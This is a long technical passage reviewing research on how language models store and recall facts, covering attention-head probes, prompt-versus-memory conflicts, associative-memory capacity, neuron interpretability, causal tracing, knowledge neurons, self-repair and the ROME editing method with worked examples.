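Late MLP layers matter much less when the prompt already contains the answer. Merullo and colleagues removed MLP layers from the top of several models and compared two versions of each task. In the capitals task, one version stated the capital in the prompt and the other required the model to recall it. Accuracy fell much faster when the model had to recall the capital, and models could still copy the capital from the prompt after many layers were removed.

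### Which heads carry the relation

The relation may be easier to detect in the outputs of individual attention heads than in their sum. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to identify which relation a passage expresses, using activations from the position just before the model produces the object. They tested four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The prompts included the full passage with the names blanked out, so words after the object could also reveal the relation.

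Given five relations to choose from and five examples of each, probes on each head's separate output were 90 to 91 percent accurate, while probes on the combined attention output reached 75 to 87 percent. Accuracy fell to about 65 percent when the researchers kept only what each head had taken from the last token of the first name. Most of the information about the relation therefore reaches the answer position from other words, as we would expect if relation heads read it from the relation's own tokens.

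Popovič and Färber's probe relied on a few heads for some relations and many for others, and they found no fixed set of heads that carries every relation. The probe was usually more precise for relations that depended on fewer heads.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe chose among 16 relations, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 40 percent for "part of" to 99 percent for "constellation". Specific relations like "constellation" have few possible objects, while almost anything can have parts. Probes also did worse when the same two things are often linked by more than one relation. For example, Paris is both in France and the capital of France, and a model's activations may represent both relations at once.

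Popovič and Färber could not separate these explanations. Passages about the same specific relation also tend to use similar words, which helps a probe, although only 5 to 8 percent of errors showed strong signs that the probe relied on this wording. The head scores explain the probe's decisions, but the researchers did not test whether the models depend on the same heads.

### When the prompt contradicts the stored fact

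When a prompt states a false attribute as well as the subject and relation, the model can either copy that attribute or recall the stored one. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) created this conflict in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* by telling models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asking for Poland's capital. They paired each of 248 countries and territories with every wrong capital, which produced nearly 63,000 prompts.

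Models gave the stored answer more often when the country appeared frequently in the training text. They were also less likely to copy a false capital if that city appeared often there. Among Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, larger models relied more on stored answers, starting with the most frequently mentioned countries.

Yu and colleagues then looked for heads that raise the logit of the stored capital relative to the false one. In Pythia 1.4B, the most influential head was in layer 15. Reversing and slightly weakening its output increased the share of copied answers from 26 to 86 percent and reduced that of stored answers from 43 to 4 percent. Strengthening the head raised stored answers only to 50 percent.

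This head's weights mainly promote geographical words, and the same intervention failed on the broader range of facts in CounterFact, so the head doesn't represent truth in general. It looks more like one of the specialised subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues described.

A second study, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), found heads that favour a stored fact by suppressing a false answer in the prompt. It used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small scored the false answer higher than the true one in 96 percent of cases. Two late heads did the most to favour the true answer over the false one. Both attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit, and neither did much to raise the logit of "Apple".

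The researchers multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five. This raised the share of cases in which the true answer won from 4 to 50 percent. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30 to 50 percent.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in both models but found that they depend heavily on the prompts. More than half of the prompts for GPT-2 concerned vehicles or electronics. Nearly all of these were about who makes a product, and the product's name usually began with the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". The intervention on the two heads made most answers true only for these topics and for internet and telecoms.

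Rewording the prompt was about as effective as changing the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, GPT-2 gave the true answer about half the time without any intervention. Strengthening the two heads as well nearly eliminated copying, but more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts then produced neither the true answer nor the false one. This is good evidence that the heads suppress copying and don't retrieve facts. If the model can't recall the fact another way, suppressing the false answer only leads to a different error.

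In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found no small group of heads with comparable control. Disabling the head that most favoured the false answer, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true one, raised true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. The relevant heads may be more spread out in this model, or the logit lens may have missed them. Newer models can still rely on a few heads to copy from the prompt. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports one to nine heads in each of five Qwen and Gemma models that were important for copying an internet address or domain name. In that study, no stored fact competed with the copied one.

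A false statement in the prompt can determine the answer without erasing the stored fact from the subject's vector. Hernandez and colleagues showed this by using their linear formula to read that vector. They gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence. Across 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J ranked the true answer first 2 percent of the time. But when they applied the formula for the relevant relation to the vector at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54 percent of cases and in the top three in 71 percent.

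## How facts are stored in the weights

The attributes that early layers add to a subject's vector come from large weight matrices, which have no separate slot for each fact. The standard theoretical model of how one matrix can hold many facts is the associative memory. It represents each fact as a pair of vectors, a key for the subject and a value for the attribute, and adds all the pairs together in the same matrix.

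### One matrix, many facts

The memory stores a pair as an outer product, v kᵀ, which is a grid of numbers. The entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the value v times the b-th number of the key k. The whole matrix is the sum of these grids:

W = Σ v_i k_iᵀ

Each key-value pair here corresponds to a fact, rather than to a neuron as in the earlier formula for an MLP layer, and each fact can be stored across the whole matrix. Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts treats an MLP's W_out as this kind of memory.

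To retrieve fact j, we multiply W by its key. Each stored pair then contributes its value, scaled by how closely its key matches the one we used, because (v_i k_iᵀ) k_j = (k_i · k_j) v_i. If every key has length 1, then k_j · k_j = 1 and

W k_j = v_j + Σ (k_i · k_j) v_i, summing over every i except j

The first term is the right answer, and the second is interference from the other facts. The interference is zero if all the keys are at right angles to each other, but a space with d dimensions has room for only d such keys.

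A small example with invented keys shows interference building up. The value for German is (1, 0) and the value for French is (0, 1). We store the mother tongues of five politicians one at a time, and test every stored fact after each addition.

| Fact added | Key | Merkel's score for German | Merkel's score for French | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel, German | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | none |
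| Macron, French | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | none |
| Hollande, French | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | none |
| Sarkozy, French | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1.4 | Merkel |
| Scholz, German | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1.4 | Merkel, Scholz |

After four facts, the rows of W are (1, 0) and (1.4, 2.4). The 1.4 is 0.6 from Hollande plus 0.8 from Sarkozy, so both facts share that weight. Multiplying W by Merkel's key gives (1, 1.4), and the memory outputs "French". Her own pair is still in the sum, but the other pairs now outweigh it.

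The nonlinear function in an MLP can reduce this interference. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) constructs an MLP whose output is approximately the same sum with each overlap k_i · k_j raised to a power, which shrinks partial matches and leaves exact matches at 1. If we cube the overlaps in the example, Merkel's five-fact scores become 0.78 for German and 0.73 for French, and all five answers are correct again.

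### How capacity grows with size

Real keys have thousands of dimensions, where random directions are almost at right angles. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 1/√d in size. Suppose every fact has its own answer and all keys and values are random vectors of length 1. A typical stored fact then adds or subtracts about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d from the score of a given wrong answer. Because the signs are random, the contributions from N facts partly cancel and typically total about √N/d in size, while the right answer scores about 1.

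For d = 1,000, the matrix has a million weights. Storing 10,000 facts produces noise of about 0.1, which is harmless. With 100,000 facts the noise is still only about 0.3, but there are so many wrong answers that the highest-scoring one usually scores above 1. The number of facts therefore has to stay well below d², the number of weights in the matrix.

Nichani and colleagues prove more generally that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of facts a linear memory or an MLP can hold grows in proportion to its number of weights. In the linear case, the proof requires every subject to have a different answer. When many subjects share an answer, as people share a mother tongue, capacity can fall from around d² to d, because the small overlaps all count towards the same wrong answer, as they did for "French" in the table.

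The researchers also trained small memories to map each token to itself, and the largest set that a memory could learn with 99 percent accuracy grew as the theory predicts. For a one-layer transformer, they proved that either the attention matrices or the MLP can hold the facts if large enough. This result makes it possible in principle that Qwen models store facts in early attention layers, as Choe and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't show that training produces such a solution.

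### How many bits a weight can hold

The theorems show how capacity grows, but not how much a real model can store. Experimenters measure that in bits. A fact that picks out one of 1,024 equally likely answers takes 10 bits, so a model that stores 2 bits per weight needs at least five weights to store it.

The 2-bit figure comes from *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), in which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral models on synthetic biographies made of names, attributes and values. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

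Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter by training GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens. Such sequences have no pattern to learn, so any success at predicting them must come from memory. The researchers measured how many fewer bits it took to specify each token using the trained model's predictions. A token drawn from 1,024 equally likely possibilities takes 10 bits to specify. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1/4, specifying it takes only 2 bits, so the model has memorised the other 8. The researchers added up these savings over larger and larger datasets until the total stopped rising.

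Storing each weight more precisely made little difference to how much information the models could hold. Models with up to about 7 million weights held an average of 3.5 bits per weight at 16-bit precision and 3.8 bits at 32-bit precision.

The 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the second as a refinement of the first. Allen-Zhu and Li's 2-bit figure is for facts about named people, and it depends on how often the model sees each fact. Morris and colleagues' 3.6-bit figure is for arbitrary sequences, and it is the most that their models memorised from any dataset. It also includes partial memory, such as a probability of 1/4 for the right answer, which might not be enough for the model to give that answer.

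How a model is trained also affects how much it stores. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted Morris and colleagues' test to random labels and found only 0.78 bits per weight, but it did not select the point in training at which each model had stored the most. For stored facts, 2 bits per weight is the more relevant estimate, and the figure is probably lower for facts that appear rarely in the training text.

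Even by the highest estimate, a model's weights can't hold all of its training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. Text can be compressed, and much of it repeats the same facts, but the model still can't keep every detail. When the researchers trained models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity, then increasingly replaced those memories with general patterns.

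### Learning the kind of answer first

A model may learn what kind of answer a relation calls for before it learns any particular fact. Nichani and colleagues proved this for a single simplified attention head trained on made-up facts. Early in training, in what they call the "hallucination" stage, the head ignores the subject and gives each answer its overall probability for that relation. When asked for the capital of Poland, for example, it would spread its prediction over many capitals. The head learns to use the subject later in training.

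This order makes sense because every fact about a capital teaches the model to answer with a capital, while only facts about Poland teach it to answer "Warsaw". If large models learn the same way, a fact they have rarely seen could remain at the first stage, and they would answer with a plausible but wrong city. The proof doesn't cover large models, which have many layers and learn from ordinary text.

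Larger models also seem to learn more from the same text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* summarises a 2024 finding that models with 7 billion weights acquire facts more effectively than models with 1 billion.

### Storing facts in the subject's vector

In the associative memory, a subject's vector only identifies the subject, and the matrices that act on it store the facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training can instead store the facts in the vector itself, so the MLP has the simpler task of selecting one.

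Their construction divides each subject's vector into blocks, one for each relation, and each block holds a code for that subject's attribute. Merkel's vector might have one block for German and another for Hamburg, her birthplace. When the prompt asks for her mother tongue, the MLP sets every block except the language block to zero. A simplified version with two blocks of two numbers works like this:

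- Merkel's vector is (1, 0 | 0, 1), where the first block encodes German and the second encodes Hamburg.
- The relation "mother tongue" subtracts 2 from each number in the birthplace block, giving (1, 0 | −2, −1).
- The nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with 0, leaving (1, 0 | 0, 0), the code for German.

The same MLP works for every subject, so it doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of facts. For N subjects and R relations, a vector with about R log N dimensions is enough. The facts still take up space because every subject needs its own vector in the token table, and the total number of weights is similar to that of an associative memory.

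Ravfogel and colleagues then checked whether training finds this solution by training one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. Models with trainable subject vectors learned all the facts for 16 relations with 128 dimensions. When the researchers froze the subject vectors at random values, as the associative memory theory assumes, the models needed at least 512 dimensions.

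The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers froze a trained model's MLP, replaced every fact with a new random one, and calculated subject vectors that encoded the new facts in the format the model had learned. Without further training, the model answered many questions about the new facts correctly, which it could not have done if the MLP had memorised the old facts.

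The two accounts also predict different errors when a model is too small for its facts. In the geometric account, a subject's attributes have to share dimensions, so the model should confuse them with one another. In undersized models with trained subject vectors, 78 to 84 percent of errors were another attribute of the same subject. In models of similar accuracy with frozen subject vectors, the share was 39 percent. Real models may make this mistake less often, because every relation in the experiment drew on the same pool of answers. In ordinary language, "Hamburg" can't answer a question about Merkel's mother tongue because it is a city, not a language.

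The evidence from large models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five of them, with up to 14 billion weights, to predict the first token of an attribute from the vector at the subject's last token. On facts the models knew from a standard Wikipedia set, the probes in three of the models ranked the right token first 53 to 55 percent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14 to 18 percent of the time. This shows that the attributes are present in a simple form, but the researchers didn't test whether the large models select them as the theory describes.

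A name like "Angela Merkel" has no entry of its own in the token table, so training can't store her attributes there. Early layers have to look them up, as an associative memory does. The probes worked best roughly 50 to 80 percent of the way through the layers, which is consistent with this. The two accounts may therefore describe successive stages of recall, with early layers looking up a subject's attributes and later ones selecting from the enriched vector.

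### Superposition and readable neurons

Researchers also disagree about whether the individual neurons involved in recall have meanings that people can understand. For years, the leading view was that most do not, because of superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. Each neuron then contributes to many unrelated features, just as each weight in the table's matrix can serve several politicians.

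Many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible cause. For instance, a network might have no more features than neurons but represent them in directions that don't line up with single neurons.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls that a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Results like this led researchers to train sparse autoencoders and study their features instead of individual neurons.

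Arora and colleagues traced part of the problem to earlier comparisons' use of the MLP's output, after W_out has mixed the neurons together. When they used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits they found in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's ability to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. Autoencoder features did no better. This kind of grammar is a general rule, though, so the result is weaker evidence about isolated facts.

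*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) extended the case to a larger Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92 percent of those MLPs' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Most neurons had a single main role.

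In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of another Qwen model, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and estimated that roughly 90 percent of these units had one main role. He thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise as a neuron's role expands during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", a combination that makes sense only to someone who knows how the neuron developed.

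Two replies question how far these results extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9 percent limit to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold on unusual inputs, such as gibberish or prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Neither reply shows that single neurons are unreadable, but a complete explanation of one prediction could involve a great many of them.

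*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was still readable even though it was spread across many neurons. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that neurons contribute jointly to a relation's facts and that no single neuron fully encodes a fact.

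A neuron's output can be easy to interpret even if the neuron doesn't hold a fact. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the model recalls the author of the fourth Gospel and when it recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, yet an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". Because the neuron adds the same thing in both cases, the facts must depend on how the weights link each subject to this neuron and others like it. *Fact Finding* could not explain how names are linked to neurons, and a readable output doesn't explain it either.

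## Whether a single fact has a location

A fact spread over many neurons could still have a location, for example if those neurons were all in one layer or if the model always retrieved the fact through the same few layers. Researchers have looked for such locations mainly by changing activations and checking whether the model still gives the right answer. They have found a general region that matters for most facts, but no single layer or small group of neurons that holds a particular fact.

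### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced, measures how far one activation can bring back a fact after the model has lost track of the subject. It compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers save every activation and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's token vectors. The model loses much of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
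3. In the restoration run, they add noise again but replace one activation, at one token and one layer, with its saved value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The total effect is the fall in probability between the first two runs. The indirect effect of an activation is how much of that probability returns when the researchers restore it:

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

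*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) traces a similar prompt. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.401, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.4.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 recalled correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token had the largest effect at layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

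A restored vector contains everything earlier layers added to it, so this result shows where the information is available but not which components supplied it. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers. At the subject's last token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name.

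They conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, not that each fact has its own layer. They also found exceptions to the rule about the last token. The decisive activations were at "Windows" when GPT-2 recalled who makes Windows Media Player, and at "Mitsubishi" when it recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found that the earliest attention layers at the subject's last token also had a strong effect in GPT-J, probably because they gather the parts of the name.

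The traced layer also changes with the wording of the prompt. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, used the same GPT-2 model to trace the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The traced layer was 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in", and 12 for a prompt that began "You can find the Eiffel Tower". Two prompts about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are a few hand-picked cases, and the layers tended to fall in a similar region of the model.

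Still, the difference between layers 16 and 20 can't mean that the lookup itself moved. Both prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower", and GPT-2's activations at a token don't depend on later tokens, so its clean activations at the name are identical in both. Either the model uses the lookup's result differently at the later words, or the random noise shifted the peak. The traced layer therefore depends on the prompt and isn't simply the location of the fact.

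### Tracing in diffusion language models

The models above all predict text from left to right. Masked diffusion language models start with masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, and every token can attend to those on both sides. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and in two left-to-right models of matching size. In all four, early to middle MLP layers at the subject's last token had a large effect on recall.

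The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even when the researchers compared facts that both kinds of model recalled with similar confidence. Dream's developers started from the weights of Qwen 2.5, so its resemblance to Qwen is weak evidence. LLaDA's resemblance to Llama is more persuasive because its developers trained it from scratch.

In LLaDA, a single layer contributes little. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) hid the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise, and scaled the indirect effect so that 1 means full recovery. No single MLP layer scored above about 0.03, but layers 0 to 8 together scored 0.936. Restoring ten layers at a time also produced a second peak, at layers 18 to 25. None of those layers stood out when tested individually, so they concluded that the peak was a sum of many small effects. The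 MLP result for GPT-2 also comes from ten-layer windows, so it may be a sum of small effects too.

Guo and colleagues found that LLaDA combines the subject with the relation before it looks up the fact. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 alone gave a score of 0.781, and adding the attention output of layer 0 raised it to 0.943. That attention layer kept 84 percent of its effect when the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation's words. Rewording a question therefore changes the lookup in LLaDA, whereas Pythia's lookup of athletes barely depended on the rest of the prompt.

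### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made a much more precise claim in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, and looked for the individual MLP neurons that express a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". To estimate each neuron's contribution to the answer, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded.

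The researchers then kept only neurons that scored highly for most rewordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of nearly 37,000 in the model. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons, while two facts with different relations shared almost none.

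The number of neurons is small partly because the researchers adjusted their cut-off until the average for each relation was between two and five. The effects were also modest for neurons that supposedly hold the fact. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the neurons' output weights to replace one answer with another, the new answer ranked first only 34 percent of the time.

Most knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas causal tracing in GPT-2 pointed to the middle layers. These findings concern different stages of recall, so they don't necessarily conflict. Dai and colleagues examined only the position of the blank, where BERT produces its answer, while the tracing result concerns the subject's last token.

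In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which is not plural but tends to appear before plural nouns. The neuron seems to track which words occur together more than it tracks a rule of grammar.

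Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities but overturned at most 5.2 percent of BERT's choices between the singular and plural forms. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests on two larger models in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.7 and 47.9 percent of the time. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

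That conclusion depends on a demanding definition of knowledge. A network could well use the same kind of component for grammar and for facts, so finding grammar neurons does not rule out fact neurons. The low success rates are stronger evidence, because if four neurons held a fact, changing them should usually change the answer. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) suggests that this usually fails because facts are spread over many neurons, as Shone and Dunlap also found.

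Some of the neurons may not hold facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated Dai and colleagues' method on 20 prompts in one layer of a language model. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring for nearly every prompt, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points, because these neurons promoted common function words instead. This shows that a neuron can strongly influence an answer without storing it, though the test was small and its result conflicts with the low overlap that Dai and colleagues found in BERT.

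### Several paths to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers a model needs in order to process the subject's name. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly with a single token.

They first looked for the layer at which the attribute is complete. They copied the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all the layers above, so that no later layer could add anything to them. The earliest layer they could copy from and still get the answer "German" marks the end of the necessary processing. On average this was layer 4.61 of Llama's 32 and layer 7.97 of Qwen's 36, though some facts took until layer 15 or 20.

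The researchers then tested which of the earlier layers were necessary. They isolated a set of layers by passing Merkel's vectors from one to the next, while every skipped layer received vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. The search always tried the longest possible jump. In their example, jumping from the token vectors to layer 5 produced "English", Gates's mother tongue, but jumping to layer 4 produced "German". From there the search could jump to layer 8. The result is a minimal path, a set of layers that no longer works if any one is removed.

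Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the path to end where the attribute was first complete. They found a different path for 80.1 percent of the prompts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much deeper in the network. Path lengths in the table count the token vectors as one step.

| | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
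|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean layer where the attribute is complete | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Mean path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |

The researchers could also join the start of a main path to the end of an alternative one. In each model, about a third of the prompts had at least one such hybrid that worked.

Nearly all the paths needed several layers, which is evidence against a fact being located in just one. The evidence that paths skip layers is more mixed. In Qwen, 79 percent of main paths skipped at least one layer, but in Llama only 33 percent did, so most of Llama's main paths are its first few layers in order.

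Even the vector at the end of a path often doesn't contain everything the model needs. When the researchers kept that vector for the later layers but replaced the subject's vectors in all earlier layers with those for Gates, the model failed on 44.5 percent of prompts in Llama and 56 percent in Qwen. Later words in the prompt apparently collect some information about the subject before the path ends.

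It is unclear whether the alternative paths play any part in normal recall. Hochman and colleagues caution that these paths appear under intervention and could be "degenerate remnants of the training process". The depth of the paths also depends on the method. Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 13.93 on average when skipped layers received Gates's vectors, and at layer 17.73 when they received a copy of Merkel's own earlier vectors. The main paths hardly changed. But the search tried only a small share of the possible combinations, so there may be many more working paths.

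### Self-repair

Models can also compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes the component look less important than it was. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 32-layer Chinchilla model on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit with how far the logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution, although it should fall by at least that much because later layers also lose their usual input.

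After the researchers removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the answer's logit more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so removing a layer that contributed 2 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6. An earlier study had attributed this kind of compensation to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this Chinchilla model's training did not use dropout.

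Self-repair doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a second copy of the fact. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair after removing single attention heads on ordinary text, although the amount varied greatly between prompts. They attribute perhaps 30 percent of the effect to the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever is left.

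Layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on factual recall, did not show the pattern. The measurements come from general text, but they suggest that in newer models a layer's output is an unreliable guide to what the residual stream will contain one layer later.

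### In what sense a fact has a location

For most facts, the best-supported location is a broad region. Recall depends on early to middle layers at the subject's tokens, usually the last one, and MLP layers contribute the most. This region appears in models of different sizes and designs, and it remains after the training that turns a model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly identical traces in the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

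A subject may have a more precise location than the facts about it. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports finding single neurons in early layers that each respond to one person or thing across aliases, misspellings and languages. Activating such a neuron at a placeholder token often let the model answer questions about the matching subject. The evidence was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in six other models. A neuron like this would help the model identify Merkel, but it would give access to everything stored about her, not just her mother tongue.

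The evidence so far doesn't support locating a single fact in one layer or a handful of neurons. A fact may not even have one fixed set of weights, since *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) argues that models store the same fact differently for different task formats. Benz and colleagues also note that tracing poorly predicts which layer is best to edit. A successful edit at a layer therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

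## Editing a fact in the weights

If MLP layers in the middle of a network look up facts about a subject, changing the right weights in one of them should change a fact the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters a single matrix, the W_out of one MLP layer. After the edit, a model that used to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German" answers "French" instead. Later methods extend the same calculation to thousands of facts.

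### Writing one fact with ROME

ROME treats W_out as an associative memory and edits it in three steps:

1. Find the key. The key k is the vector that enters W_out at the last token of "Angela Merkel". It varies with the preceding text, so ROME averages it over 50 short random openings, each followed by her name.
2. Find the value. Gradient descent searches for a vector v that makes the model answer "French" when v replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Angela Merkel is a", so that v still represents the same person. No weights change in this step.
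3. Change W_out so that k retrieves v, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K and V hold the keys and values already in the layer. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that solves

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

Assume that the current matrix W is already the best fit to the stored pairs, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, the vector Λ, and setting the derivative to zero gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Therefore

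Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

and the requirement that Ŵk = v fixes Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / (C⁻¹k · k)

The change is rank-one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. It shifts the output for any key x by Λ times the dot product (C⁻¹k) · x, so keys at right angles to C⁻¹k keep their old values.

A two-dimensional example with invented keys shows why C matters. The value for German is (1, 0) and the value for French is (0, 1). Merkel's key is (1, 0), Helmut Kohl's is (0.6, 0.8), and the layer stores German for both. To make Merkel's answer French, the layer's output for her key k has to change by v − Wk = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The simplest update multiplies this change by k, while ROME multiplies it by C⁻¹k. C has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), so C⁻¹k = (1, −0.75).

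| Update | Rows of the matrix | Merkel's output | Kohl's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) and (0, 0) | (1, 0), German | (1, 0), German |
| Along Merkel's key | (0, 0.5) and (1, 0) | (0, 1), French | (0.4, 0.6), French |
| ROME | (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75) | (0, 1), French | (1, 0), German |

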